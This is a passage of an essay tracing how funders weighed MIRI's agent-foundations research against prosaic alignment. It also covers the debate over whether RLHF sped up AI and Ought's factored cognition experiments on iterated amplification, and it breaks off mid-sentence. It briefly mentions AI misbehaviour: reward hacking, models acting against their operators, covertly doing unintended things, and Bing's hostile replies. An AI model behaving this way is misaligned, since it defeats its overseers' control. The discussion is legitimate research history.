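Dewey also thought that very promising research would have won more strong advocates among AI researchers. He considered whether they lacked interest because MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in an unusual style, since he had seen this happen in philosophy. He believed that MIRI had significantly advanced the philosophy of decision-making, yet few professional philosophers had taken up its work. However, he knew philosophers who had seriously evaluated that work and thought well of it. He regarded the technical advisers as among the best-qualified outsiders to assess highly reliable agent design, and most of them remained unconvinced after long discussions. AI researchers had also taken up some of MIRI's other topics, such as how to build systems that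 accept correction. These considerations brought his estimate to 20%.

He then reduced this to 10% because other research might solve the same problems. His main candidate relied heavily on Christiano's writing. In most machine learning, a system develops its own way of making decisions as it learns to score well. Dewey wanted developers to train the reasoning itself, so that each step matched what people demonstrated or approved of. A very harmful decision could then come only from a series of steps that people endorsed. Developers could also train the system to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before it acted. (Ought, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy later funded, tested a related idea.)

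A system of this kind would not need to understand people perfectly. Christiano had argued that even a vague understanding would be enough to see that users would not approve of being killed. A system that roughly understood what users wanted would ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would help it correct its remaining errors. Dewey's estimate was no higher than 75% because his arguments were loose and researchers had done very little work on the approach. Very powerful systems might be much harder to build this way, and making them reliable might require some of MIRI's theory.

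Dewey did not say exactly how the figures fit together. If the other research would make MIRI's unnecessary in 75% of cases, whatever else happened, the 20% would fall to 5%. There are good reasons for a higher figure. One approach can be more promising without making the other unnecessary, and Dewey wrote that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about MIRI's approach. He also gave a lot of weight to the disagreement of thoughtful and dedicated researchers at MIRI, and thought it would be a mistake to put only a 1% chance on their being closer to the truth than he was.

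### Why a 10% chance was worth funding

Dewey added three considerations to decide how much money the research should get. The most important was field-building, the effect of a grant on the number of capable researchers in the field. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at the time to come from this. Agent foundations did poorly on field-building because few AI researchers found it attractive. Funding machine learning work was a better way to get people who understood modern AI to think about alignment.

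Replaceability, or how likely it is that someone else would fund or do the work anyway, favoured MIRI. To use invented numbers, suppose a machine learning project has a 30% chance of being very helpful, but there is an 80% chance that someone else would do it without the grant. Funding it adds only 6 percentage points to the chance of getting the benefit. Funding a project that nobody else would do, with a 10% chance of being equally helpful, adds the full 10. Dewey thought AI researchers and other funders were much more likely to neglect MIRI's research, so a grant would make more difference if the research turned out to matter.

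MIRI could also use more money straight away, whereas most other safety research needed a lot of Open Philanthropy's scarce staff time as well as funding.

These considerations made Dewey more enthusiastic about other technical research than about highly reliable agent design, but he was still excited to fund some of the latter. He wanted enough of it to show whether it could apply to advanced AI, and to give AI researchers a chance to encounter it and become advocates. MIRI already seemed about the right size for this, so he was ambivalent about funding its expansion. His argument justifies continuing a line of research that is unlikely to succeed, but it gives weaker support for adding more researchers.

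Timelines mattered less to Dewey's reasoning than to Christiano's. They mainly affected how likely he thought MIRI's formalisms were to apply, since he thought AI that arrived early was more likely to resemble existing machine learning. He could have expected AI to take 50 years and still preferred machine learning research for its effect on recruitment.

### The replies

Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary but changed the claim about minor mistakes. He thought that many apparently small mistakes, made early in the design process, would leave a system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to a choice made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of each piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

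Soares did not expect every flaw in an advanced system to cause a catastrophe. He thought a careful team would most likely either fail to build such a system or see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. He believed better theory would make many failures easier to deal with. For example, Bayesian probability helps to justify methods in machine learning, and he hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would do something similar. He thought AIXI had had limited influence partly because it combined ideas that the field was already using.

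Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, later traced some of the confusion in this debate to four different arguments for the research:

- Incidental utility: the research improves understanding of some topics that matter for safety, whether or not it is the best use of anyone's time.
- Deconfusion: researchers need to become less confused about agents and reasoning before they can align advanced AI, even if they never arrive at an exact theory.
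- Precise specification: an exact theory would let people build at least one advanced system that they understood from the ground up.
- Prediction: an exact theory would let people predict roughly what any AI system would do, including an opaque neural network.

Dewey's 25% is a good measure of the arguments that require an exact theory, because he was asking whether complete descriptions would apply to real systems. Soares's replies are closer to the deconfusion view, on which agent foundations could help people who build neural networks even if its formalisms described no neural network well. That view is easier for MIRI to defend but harder for a funder to check, because outsiders can't easily tell whether researchers have become less confused.

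Another commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising partly because it was newer. The commenter estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much public discussion as MIRI's, so critics had had less chance to find problems with it. By the end of 2016, Christiano had added notes to one of his posts saying that he no longer considered a particular difficulty the most serious one. The commenter took this to mean that he had found harder ones.

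Christiano agreed with the basic point but countered that he was already writing code and pseudocode, which made his ideas easier to criticise usefully than MIRI's. He also expected MIRI to face many of the same problems eventually. For example, a learning system may choose a hypothesis that fits its past data but fails badly in a new situation, and he saw a similar weakness in MIRI's idealised reasoners. Dewey added that he found the case for Christiano's work more solid and much easier to understand, even though Christiano was the only person making it. The objection still seems reasonable for a figure as high as 75%, given that Dewey described his own arguments as loose.

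The same commenter also questioned the choice of advisers. All four had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, so they might share a blind spot. By 2017 Christiano and Amodei also worked at OpenAI, which had received a grant from Open Philanthropy, and there was no sign that Open Philanthropy had asked similarly critical outsiders to assess that grant. Another participant could not think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had begun with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. The commenter replied by listing others who knew the work well, including Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski.

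The advisers had a clear conflict of interest, since they were judging an alternative to their own research. However, Open Philanthropy reported that Christiano, who had the most developed rival proposal, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. It suggested that this might be because he had thought about the relevant topics the longest and understood the alignment problem more deeply. His optimism is evidence against simple self-interest, but it does not rule out a shared taste in research. If a deeper understanding of alignment made people more favourable to MIRI, the average of the four advisers' opinions was probably too unfavourable.

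### MIRI's own machine learning agenda

MIRI was already starting to work on machine learning when the review took place. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its team would spend most of its time for at least a year studying what to do if methods like those of the day produced AGI. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had suggested many of the initial ideas. In slides for a talk that August, MIRI (2016) explained that the agenda concentrated on the possibility of AGI within 20 years. The agenda was prosaic alignment research in Christiano's sense, although nearly all of it was theoretical.

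In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out eight problems, including how to make a system notice when its training examples are ambiguous. They retold an old story about a neural network that was supposed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. A better system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask what to do.

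Another problem was how to keep a system close to ordinary examples of what people want. In its announcement, MIRI imagined giving a system detailed information about 100 burritos and asking it to make more. The system might make extremely small ones, because they are cheaper and still count as burritos. Other problems included how to train a system to explain its actions so that people can judge them, and how to make it stop once it has done a job well enough instead of searching for the best result.

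Several of these problems overlapped with those in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Taylor and colleagues explained that they chose broader, less explored questions and spent less time on areas where existing research could help. They also wanted much stronger guarantees than machine learning researchers usually ask for, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

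Open Philanthropy did not thoroughly review MIRI's machine learning agenda, because MIRI had done very little work on it. It thought it might rate this research more highly than agent foundations, and gave this as one reason for the $500,000 grant. It also thought MIRI might have less of an advantage over other researchers in work closer to standard machine learning. It planned a deeper reassessment in two years. To keep Open Philanthropy's support after that, MIRI would probably need to make a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, get impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or do good in some other way.

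The machine learning agenda produced little. In August 2016 MIRI (2016) expected modest progress on it and named Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey to work on it. The following spring, in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI scored the past year's progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). It classified most of the machine learning agenda under error tolerance, which means keeping a system safe even when its goals are slightly wrong, and specifying values. Error tolerance scored 1 and specifying values scored 2. Soares had predicted 3 for both, and he expected only 1 for each in 2017. Logical uncertainty, a core topic of agent foundations, had scored 5.

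Taylor, who officially led the machine learning agenda, later said that she had made some headway on the problem illustrated by the tanks, but in retrospect thought it was probably a dead end. Her main explanation was that the problems were very hard. She and her colleagues had mostly chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, without any strong intuition about how to solve them. MIRI's researchers preferred pure theory, but for many of these problems nobody could say mathematically what would count as a solution. Taylor also spent much of her time on other work, including logical induction.

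This was a fairly weak test of prosaic alignment, because a few people worked on the agenda part-time for about a year and ran hardly any experiments. Christiano had hoped that knowing roughly what kind of system to align would make the theoretical problems much easier, but their work suggests that it did not.

By spring 2017, MIRI's staff also thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. MIRI concluded, much as Christiano had, that AGI was therefore more likely to share features with existing machine learning. But it began new exploratory research rather than return to the eight problems. It would keep this research private at least through late 2017, partly to avoid publishing anything that might speed up AI development. In the *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update*, it said it wanted to hire software engineers, particularly ones with machine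 learning experience, to help try out some ideas in practice. Between 2017 and 2020, its main focus moved from agent foundations to new research that involved much more engineering.

### Why the grants grew

Open Philanthropy renewed its support after only a year, in October 2017, with $3.75 million over three years. This was more in total than the $3 million it had decided against in 2016, but slightly less per year. The money was general support, which means it was not tied to a particular project.

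| Award | Amount | Period | Main stated reason for the size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Signals some value without endorsing full funding |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive outside review, and less concern about signalling |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |

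The general grants add up to $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work.

Logical induction was the main reason for the 2017 increase. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed it very positively, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it was now more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. The review partly answered Dewey's complaint that the research had few advocates, but it did not directly answer the advisers' objection that such work was unlikely to help with deep learning. MIRI had received more money because of the research that the advisers considered least relevant to early AI,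 while the agenda meant for early AI had stalled.

The other reason for the larger grant was that Open Philanthropy was funding more AI safety work overall. In 2016 it had made few grants in the field, and a large grant to MIRI might have looked like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. By late 2017 it had made several more, so it worried less about this and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

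From 2019, a committee set the grant amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* says the committee consisted of staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. Its members read material from each organisation and discussed how much more money it could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, and could vote to save some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals to get the final grants.

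Averaging gives a strong supporter more influence than a majority vote would. If three members propose giving an organisation $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, it receives $3 million, although two of the three wanted to give less. Open Philanthropy chose this method to leave room for individual judgment. It had struggled to decide how large these grants should be, and it admitted that it was vetting the organisations less closely than it would have liked. It also warned that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. It closed the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its own teams.

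Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records that the 2019 grant supplemented the one from 2017, and that Open Philanthropy increased the 2019 grant that November. For both 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy wrote only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgments had determined the amount. The committee was comparing MIRI with other large grantees in the effective altruism community, some of which did not work on AI. Its votes are therefore poor evidence of how Open Philanthropy compared agent foundations with machine learning research, even though they determined 71% of Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI.

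The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had ever received. MIRI (2020) announced that the grant and money still due from 2019 would together provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Those budgets must have been about $7.3 million a year, compared with $1.75 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy's share had risen only from about half to roughly 60% since 2017, so its funding increased mostly because MIRI's budget grew.

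Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750 of the 2020 funding. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide the remaining $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later decided not to proceed with their partnership, and other funders covered his share. MIRI also announced $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

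These were general grants, so MIRI decided how to use them, and by 2019 much of its work was private. Not all of the $10.4 million from 2019 and 2020 should be counted as money for agent foundations, because MIRI had moved its main focus elsewhere. Too little about the new research is public to say how much of it was prosaic alignment.

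## How smaller donors and funds judged the same choice

Smaller donors often asked different questions from Open Philanthropy's, and some ranked agent foundations above machine learning research. Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI after MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, but a smaller donor who writes under the name Larks stopped giving because of that change. Larks had supported MIRI for years because hardly anyone else would do the same work.

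### Work that nobody else would do

Larks, who had a background in institutional investment, reviewed AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks compared each organisation's papers with its budget, and in later reviews also considered its savings. Larks announced each year's donations in a simple letter-substitution cipher so readers could reach their own conclusions first.

Replaceability, or whether the work would happen without a donor's money, was important in these comparisons. Dewey had counted it in MIRI's favor but still preferred machine learning research overall. Larks expected companies to solve some safety problems for commercial reasons. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, had strong incentives to prevent accidents, so a donor could add little. No company had a similar reason to study how an agent should reason about other agents it creates.

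In the review for 2017, Larks called MIRI's turn towards machine learning a mistake, but noted that MIRI's output had changed less than expected. Most of it was still on agent foundations, which Larks thought few people outside MIRI would work on, even among those worried about AI. Open Philanthropy had tentatively leaned towards the machine learning agenda, but Larks preferred agent foundations. Larks described MIRI's work as a "long-shot bet" and made a significant donation.

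If few people want to pursue a line of research, a donation makes more difference to whether it happens, but their lack of interest may also be a sign that it is unpromising. Dewey had lowered his estimate of MIRI's work because so few AI researchers advocated it, whereas Larks treated its neglect mainly as a reason to give. Larks's view is sensible if researchers avoid agent foundations for reasons unrelated to its value, for instance because it is hard to publish or has no commercial use.

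Larks's favourite paper of 2017 was possibly one by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who trained AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. Larks now saw Christiano's approach as a promising way to bring safety into mainstream machine learning. But OpenAI and DeepMind had plenty of money, and a private donor could hardly affect what they did. Larks could therefore value prosaic alignment as research and still consider it a poor use of donations.

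In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default. Larks accepted that secrecy might be necessary if the results could speed up dangerous AI, but an organisation with no results to show for its money could give the same reason. Larks still described MIRI's research as highly non-replaceable, but gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose research was much closer to machine learning, and to a small institute that studied several kinds of catastrophe. Larks's refusal to fund unseen results looks reasonable in hindsight, because in December 2020 MIRI said that the new research it had begun in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding the programmes down.

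Larks came close to donating to Ought in 2018, calling it a very valuable project, but decided that it needed money slightly less than some other groups did. Ought had about half a year's expenses in reserve and was applying to Open Philanthropy for more funding. Larks also admitted to understanding Ought less well than other organisations, partly because it was new and did not focus on publishing papers.

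By the end of 2021, Ought had about $3.8 million, enough for nearly two years of planned spending, and was building a research assistant called Elicit. Its main paper that year tested how well language models could sort real-world texts after seeing a few examples, and Larks labelled the paper as work on AI capabilities. Redwood Research, which Larks described as doing highly practical safety work, had ample funding and did not expect more money to increase its output much. The Alignment Research Center was not looking for donations either.

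Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund that year, explaining that many of the best research groups were companies, already had enough money, or disclosed too little for outsiders to judge them. These reasons suggest that by 2021 a donor who favoured prosaic alignment would have struggled to find an organisation that needed a small donation, though they are little evidence of whether it was the better research. Larks also had many conflicts of interest by then, not all of which could be made public, and asked readers not to treat the donation as a recommendation.

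### Covering different assumptions

A funder could also support MIRI without believing that its approach was the most likely to work. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) that different teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knows what advanced AI will look like.

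The assumption most relevant to prosaic alignment concerns how closely future systems will resemble current ones. If general AI uses reinforcement learning, it will probably exploit flaws in its reward more cleverly than current systems do, so it makes sense to test current systems. People who expect less similarity have more reason to work from first principles or look for safer designs. Krakovna placed industry safety researchers nearer the first view and MIRI nearer the second. She added that experiments on current systems might teach general lessons even if future systems were different.

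She thought a line of research was worth having if it covered a reasonable set of assumptions that others had missed. She considered MIRI's controversial research quite useful because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. She also saw gaps within machine learning. Few people were studying the safety of less popular training methods, or of AI systems built from many separate parts that could check one another. Nearly all research on reward hacking was abstract and needed more experiments, while research on side effects needed a better definition of "side effect".

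Her argument also helps Christiano. He expected future AI to resemble current systems, but much of his work was theoretical, an unusual combination in 2017.

A portfolio still needs proportions. As an invented example, suppose there is a 70% chance that powerful AI will resemble current systems, and that research based on either assumption is useful only if the assumption turns out to be true. The best division of a budget depends on how quickly the returns diminish:

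| How the benefit grows with spending | Share for similar AI | Share for different AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every dollar adds the same benefit | 100% | 0% |
| Four times the money brings twice the benefit | 84% | 16% |
| Every doubling adds the same benefit | 70% | 30% |

A funder could accept the whole argument and still give most of its money to machine learning work. Dewey already held a similar position, since he wanted to keep MIRI at about its existing size.

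Krakovna advised grantmakers to keep bringing in researchers with different backgrounds, as she thought the Future of Life Institute's first grants had done. She was also interested in the idea of removing weak proposals and drawing lots among the rest. In 2018, Larks discussed another proposal for research lotteries and doubted that they would change much, because reviewers might raise the standard for entering the draw. The Future of Life Institute's second round, also in 2018, was narrower than its first. It divided $2 million among ten people, mostly university professors, and focused more on AGI.

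### Christiano's own grants

Christiano himself offered funding for alignment research. In *AI alignment topics*, he asked for "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. He expected to fund topics outside the usual research paradigms in machine learning and AI, or people with unusual backgrounds, though he would not reject a project for being too traditional.

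His list of twenty topics included both prosaic alignment and agent foundations. Some were about machine learning, such as how few human judgments a learning system needs, or how to understand the inside of a large model well enough to prevent it from acting against its operators. Another was to find a formal account of learning that avoids the pathological hypotheses that cause problems for logical induction, MIRI's best-known result. He also asked whether anyone could design an aligned AI with the help of a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can do calculations no real computer could. If this were still difficult, a lack of computing power could not be the obstacle.

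This was consistent with Christiano's 2016 argument. He had said that prosaic alignment should be the largest focus of the whole field, but a grantmaker has to decide where the next dollar will help most. He said he had chosen topics that seemed "particularly likely to be neglected", and conventional machine learning research had other sources of support. Christiano, the most prominent advocate of prosaic alignment, was therefore using much the same test that had led Larks to MIRI.

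### The two smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund had little influence on this choice at first. According to Larks, by the end of 2017 it had made one fairly small grant related to AI safety and still held 96% of its money. Donors complained, and in 2018 the fund got new managers and began regular grant rounds. It came to specialise in people and projects that individual donors would have struggled to find themselves.

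By 2021, most of the fund's money went to AI, but its largest grants that year were not specifically for prosaic alignment. They were $572,000 for forecasting research and $250,000 to each of two doctoral students. The fund also supported independent researchers, some of whom worked on theoretical questions about agents. Larks thought this support was extremely valuable and wanted skilled people to be able to make a career of independent research. The fund had also supported MIRI in 2020.

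The Survival and Flourishing Fund combined the judgments of many assessors, so its grants did not reflect any one person's view of alignment. Its largest grant in 2021 was $2.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund. It gave $1.9 million to the organisation behind LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion about alignment, and the same amount to a British policy group. David Krueger's machine learning group at Cambridge, which received $1 million, was the clearest candidate for prosaic alignment work among the seven largest recipients. MIRI, Ought, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center were not among the seven.

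These grants look more like choices between applicants than judgments of prosaic alignment. Individual managers could have much firmer opinions about it. Oliver Habryka, who helped run the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, later became a leading critic of the best-known piece of prosaic alignment research.

### Does the research speed up AI?

In 2017 Larks gave little credit to papers that made existing systems safer without addressing the larger problems, because such work "probably accelerates unsafe human-level AI". A system that does what its users want is easier to sell, and sales bring in money for the next, more powerful system. Companies also have a reason to do this research without charitable funding.

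Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of the paper Larks liked so much, became the main test case. People compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and training rewards the system for behaviour the second model rates highly. Christiano and his colleagues used this to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, including ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

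Two months after that release, Christiano (2023) defended his part in the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Before 2017, he recalled, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they were not interested in the deeper difficulties, such as what to do when people cannot tell whether an answer is good. He wanted a basic version that worked so that researchers could study its failures and build better methods on it.

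Christiano did not think this had sped up AI very much. He thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered to their profits. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early work on language models, had sped up AI progress in that period by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He also feared that holding back useful products would only postpone investment and make its eventual rise more abrupt.

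Habryka disagreed in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited RLHF with at least half of this. He also doubted that other companies would soon have done the same. Anthropic was the only other leading developer with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

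Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it easy for many people to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have had a similar effect by training the model on well-written conversations. He estimated that the release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. If RLHF accounted for half of Habryka's figure, it brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks.

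The participants had two main comparisons, but neither isolated the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3 on answers that people rated highly and a later version with RLHF. Christiano had seen real but modest differences between them on similar tasks, but the models may also have learned from different data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. He believed, based on another commenter's guess, that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and he thought the result was commercially unviable. Someone else blamed poor training data, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. *Foom & Doom 2* later emphasized imitation, which gave Christiano some support.

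One critic objected that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right, and the two complaints also weaken each other, so a funder cannot count both at full strength against the same grant. The sooner companies would have developed RLHF by themselves, the less anyone else could have sped them up by developing it first.

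The objection also applies more strongly to some prosaic alignment work than to others. In another discussion, a commenter suggested leaving ordinary RLHF to the companies and working on the problems it would not solve. Another participant replied that companies might not try more distinctive versions, such as Redwood's attempt to make a model's error rate extremely low. Theoretical research that produces no usable method is even less likely to speed up a product, at least in the short run.

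Christiano found another criticism more compelling, that the benefits had arrived late. Most of the methods he hoped to build on RLHF did not work well with models of GPT-3's size and seemed to start working only with later ones. Safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on ideas that suited smaller models. He had expected debate between AI systems, and splitting hard tasks into easier ones, to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

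## Ought and the test of breaking questions into parts

Before language models were good enough to help much, Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco, began testing whether hard questions could be split into easier ones. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded it. Christiano donated to it and sat on its board. Most of its early experiments involved only people, but they count as prosaic alignment because Ought wanted to know whether Christiano's plan for training scaled-up models could work.

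### Iterated amplification

Training on people's judgments, as in the backflip experiment, works only if people can tell good performance from bad. Nobody can quickly judge a design for a city's transit system, and waiting ten years to see how it turns out is too slow for training.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method for such tasks called iterated amplification:

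1. A person receives a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of an AI model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, without the person or the smaller questions.
4. The person now has better assistants and can answer harder questions with them, so the cycle repeats.

At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone and the model learns only the simplest answers. It then helps the person answer slightly harder questions and learns from those answers.

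In one of their test tasks, a rule sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the question is where a given number ends up after 16 applications. The questioner can look up the result of one application, so two lookups give the result of two. The model learns to answer two-application questions in one step. Asking the improved model twice then gives the result of four applications, and two more rounds of training extend this to eight and then 16. In principle, 20 such rounds could produce a model that gives answers that would otherwise take about a million lookups (2²⁰), without anyone ever doing them all.

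On five tasks of this sort, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to break up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a simple program took the person's place, and every task had a known method of breaking it up. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people could do the same with interesting real-world questions.

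Supporters hoped this method would produce aligned models because the model would learn what counts as a good answer from how a person chooses the smaller questions and weighs the results. Nobody would have to write down a reward. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the model imitates the assisted person, who also checks on it during training with the help of other copies of the model.

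### The factored cognition hypothesis

Iterated amplification works only if a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. The advantage can be small, since the model can learn from even a 10% improvement, but it has to persist as the questions get harder. Ought studied this under the name factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard reasoning into small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the context.

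Stuhlmüller had in mind people who would each spend perhaps 15 minutes on a question without knowing why anyone had asked it. Companies also divide up work, but an engineer who designs a battery for an electric car knows about the car and may have spent years learning the trade. A model needs many examples to imitate, and it is much easier to collect thousands of examples of 15 minutes' work than of ten years' work. The limit also forces people to write down whatever they pass on, so others can inspect the reasoning.

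Christiano and colleagues gave the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system. In shortened form, it breaks down like this:

- How useful would each design be?
  - Which groups of passengers would it serve badly?
  - How often would it be out of service?
- How much would each design cost?
  - What did comparable projects cost to build?
  - How does this project differ from them?
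- What could go wrong with each design?

Someone can find out what comparable projects cost without knowing that a city has to choose between two designs. The person answering the main question reads three short answers and decides how much reliability is worth paying for, which is partly a value judgment.

The same example also shows how the method might fail. Suppose one design is cheap because it uses old signalling equipment, which will also make it break down more often. The person working on costs knows about the equipment, but the person working on reliability does not. Unless someone mentions it or asks about it, the final answer will reflect the design's low cost but not its unreliability.

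Stuhlmüller thought the hardest problems would be those that normally require people to learn concepts over a long period. A reader who has done all the earlier exercises in a mathematics textbook may manage a problem halfway through, but a newcomer with 15 minutes has no time to do those exercises. In principle, a group working this way can carry out any computation, because its members can follow the steps of any program, but it was an open question whether people who each saw so little could come up with the right program.

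### Yudkowsky's objections

In March 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of amplification, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky first objected that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. The room may hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside does not understand a word and could not use the conversation to order a meal they like. Similarly, a large group of good people could carry out a harmful program one step at a time if none of them understood what it did.

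Christiano replied that he was not relying on good parts to make a good whole. He thought misalignment came from specific pressures, such as a search for whatever scores best. He planned to start with weak systems that did no harmful searching and combine them in ways that did not introduce any. He agreed that if the combined system carried out a harmful search anyway, the original problem would return.

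Yudkowsky also doubted that such a group could be very capable. He imagined workers who each have one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra in that time. He did not see how any number of them could invent an advanced technique for training neural networks, which depends on calculus, without running a program they did not understand. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far people can break up intellectual work. He hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and then run the experiment.

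Yudkowsky's critique ended with imitation, which he considered the most interesting part of the plan. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. Ordinary training offers no such assurance, because it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals. However, imitating something perfectly can be harder than outperforming it. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator and still cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that a system able to imitate people this well would already be dangerously powerful, so developers would need to solve alignment before they could use the method.

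Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He hoped that a smarter overseer could look inside a weaker model and recognise when the model had chosen an action because of its harmful effects, and that researchers could find the rare situations in which a model would behave badly. He considered both problems hard, and said he would largely give up hope for his approach if either proved impossible. Amplification therefore depended on two further lines of research. Experiments on splitting up questions could test whether a group would be capable enough, but even complete success would not have shown that the resulting AI system was safe.

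Yudkowsky, the leading critic of amplification, did not think the plan would work as it stood, yet he recommended that donors give Christiano as much money as he could use. He thought that addressing even one real difficulty was a rare achievement for an idea.

### Programming in relay

In July 2018, Ought (2018) reported that it had run only informal tests with single users, and admitted that it should already have tried basic experiments with several people. It had spent much of its time on software for dividing up questions, and expected to rewrite large parts of that software.

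From September to November 2018, Ought asked volunteers to solve programming puzzles in relay. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors, had suggested the format. Each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle that required some mathematics as well as code, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the puzzle before. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four.

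Ought estimated that one of these players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle alone. Working in relay, the players spent an average of 72 minutes on each puzzle and solved only a tenth of them. But they spread their time unevenly, and 15 of the puzzles had chains of no more than five people.

One player later recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes that had no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when someone earlier had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on one puzzle for ten minutes each. They made substantial progress but struggled to find a mistake in a single line of code, which was still there at the end.

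Ought concluded that inexperienced players were probably less efficient working in relay than working alone. It went no further because it had not compared the two rigorously and players might improve with practice. The relay was also a loose test of factored cognition, because every player saw the original puzzle and everything written so far, while the hypothesis concerns people who see only their own piece.

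### Judging arguments one step at a time

In 2019 Ought switched its experiments from producing answers to judging them. If people could check an expert's argument in small pieces, developers might be able to reward AI systems for good arguments that no single person could follow. By October, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments.

Ought published the main results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film took a progressive view of gender. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges saw one step without the rest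 of the argument or the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. An argument passed only if the judges accepted every step.

The main analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only a claim gave a median estimate of 50% that it was true. The table shows how well the combined judgments separated true claims from false ones as the judges received more of the argument.

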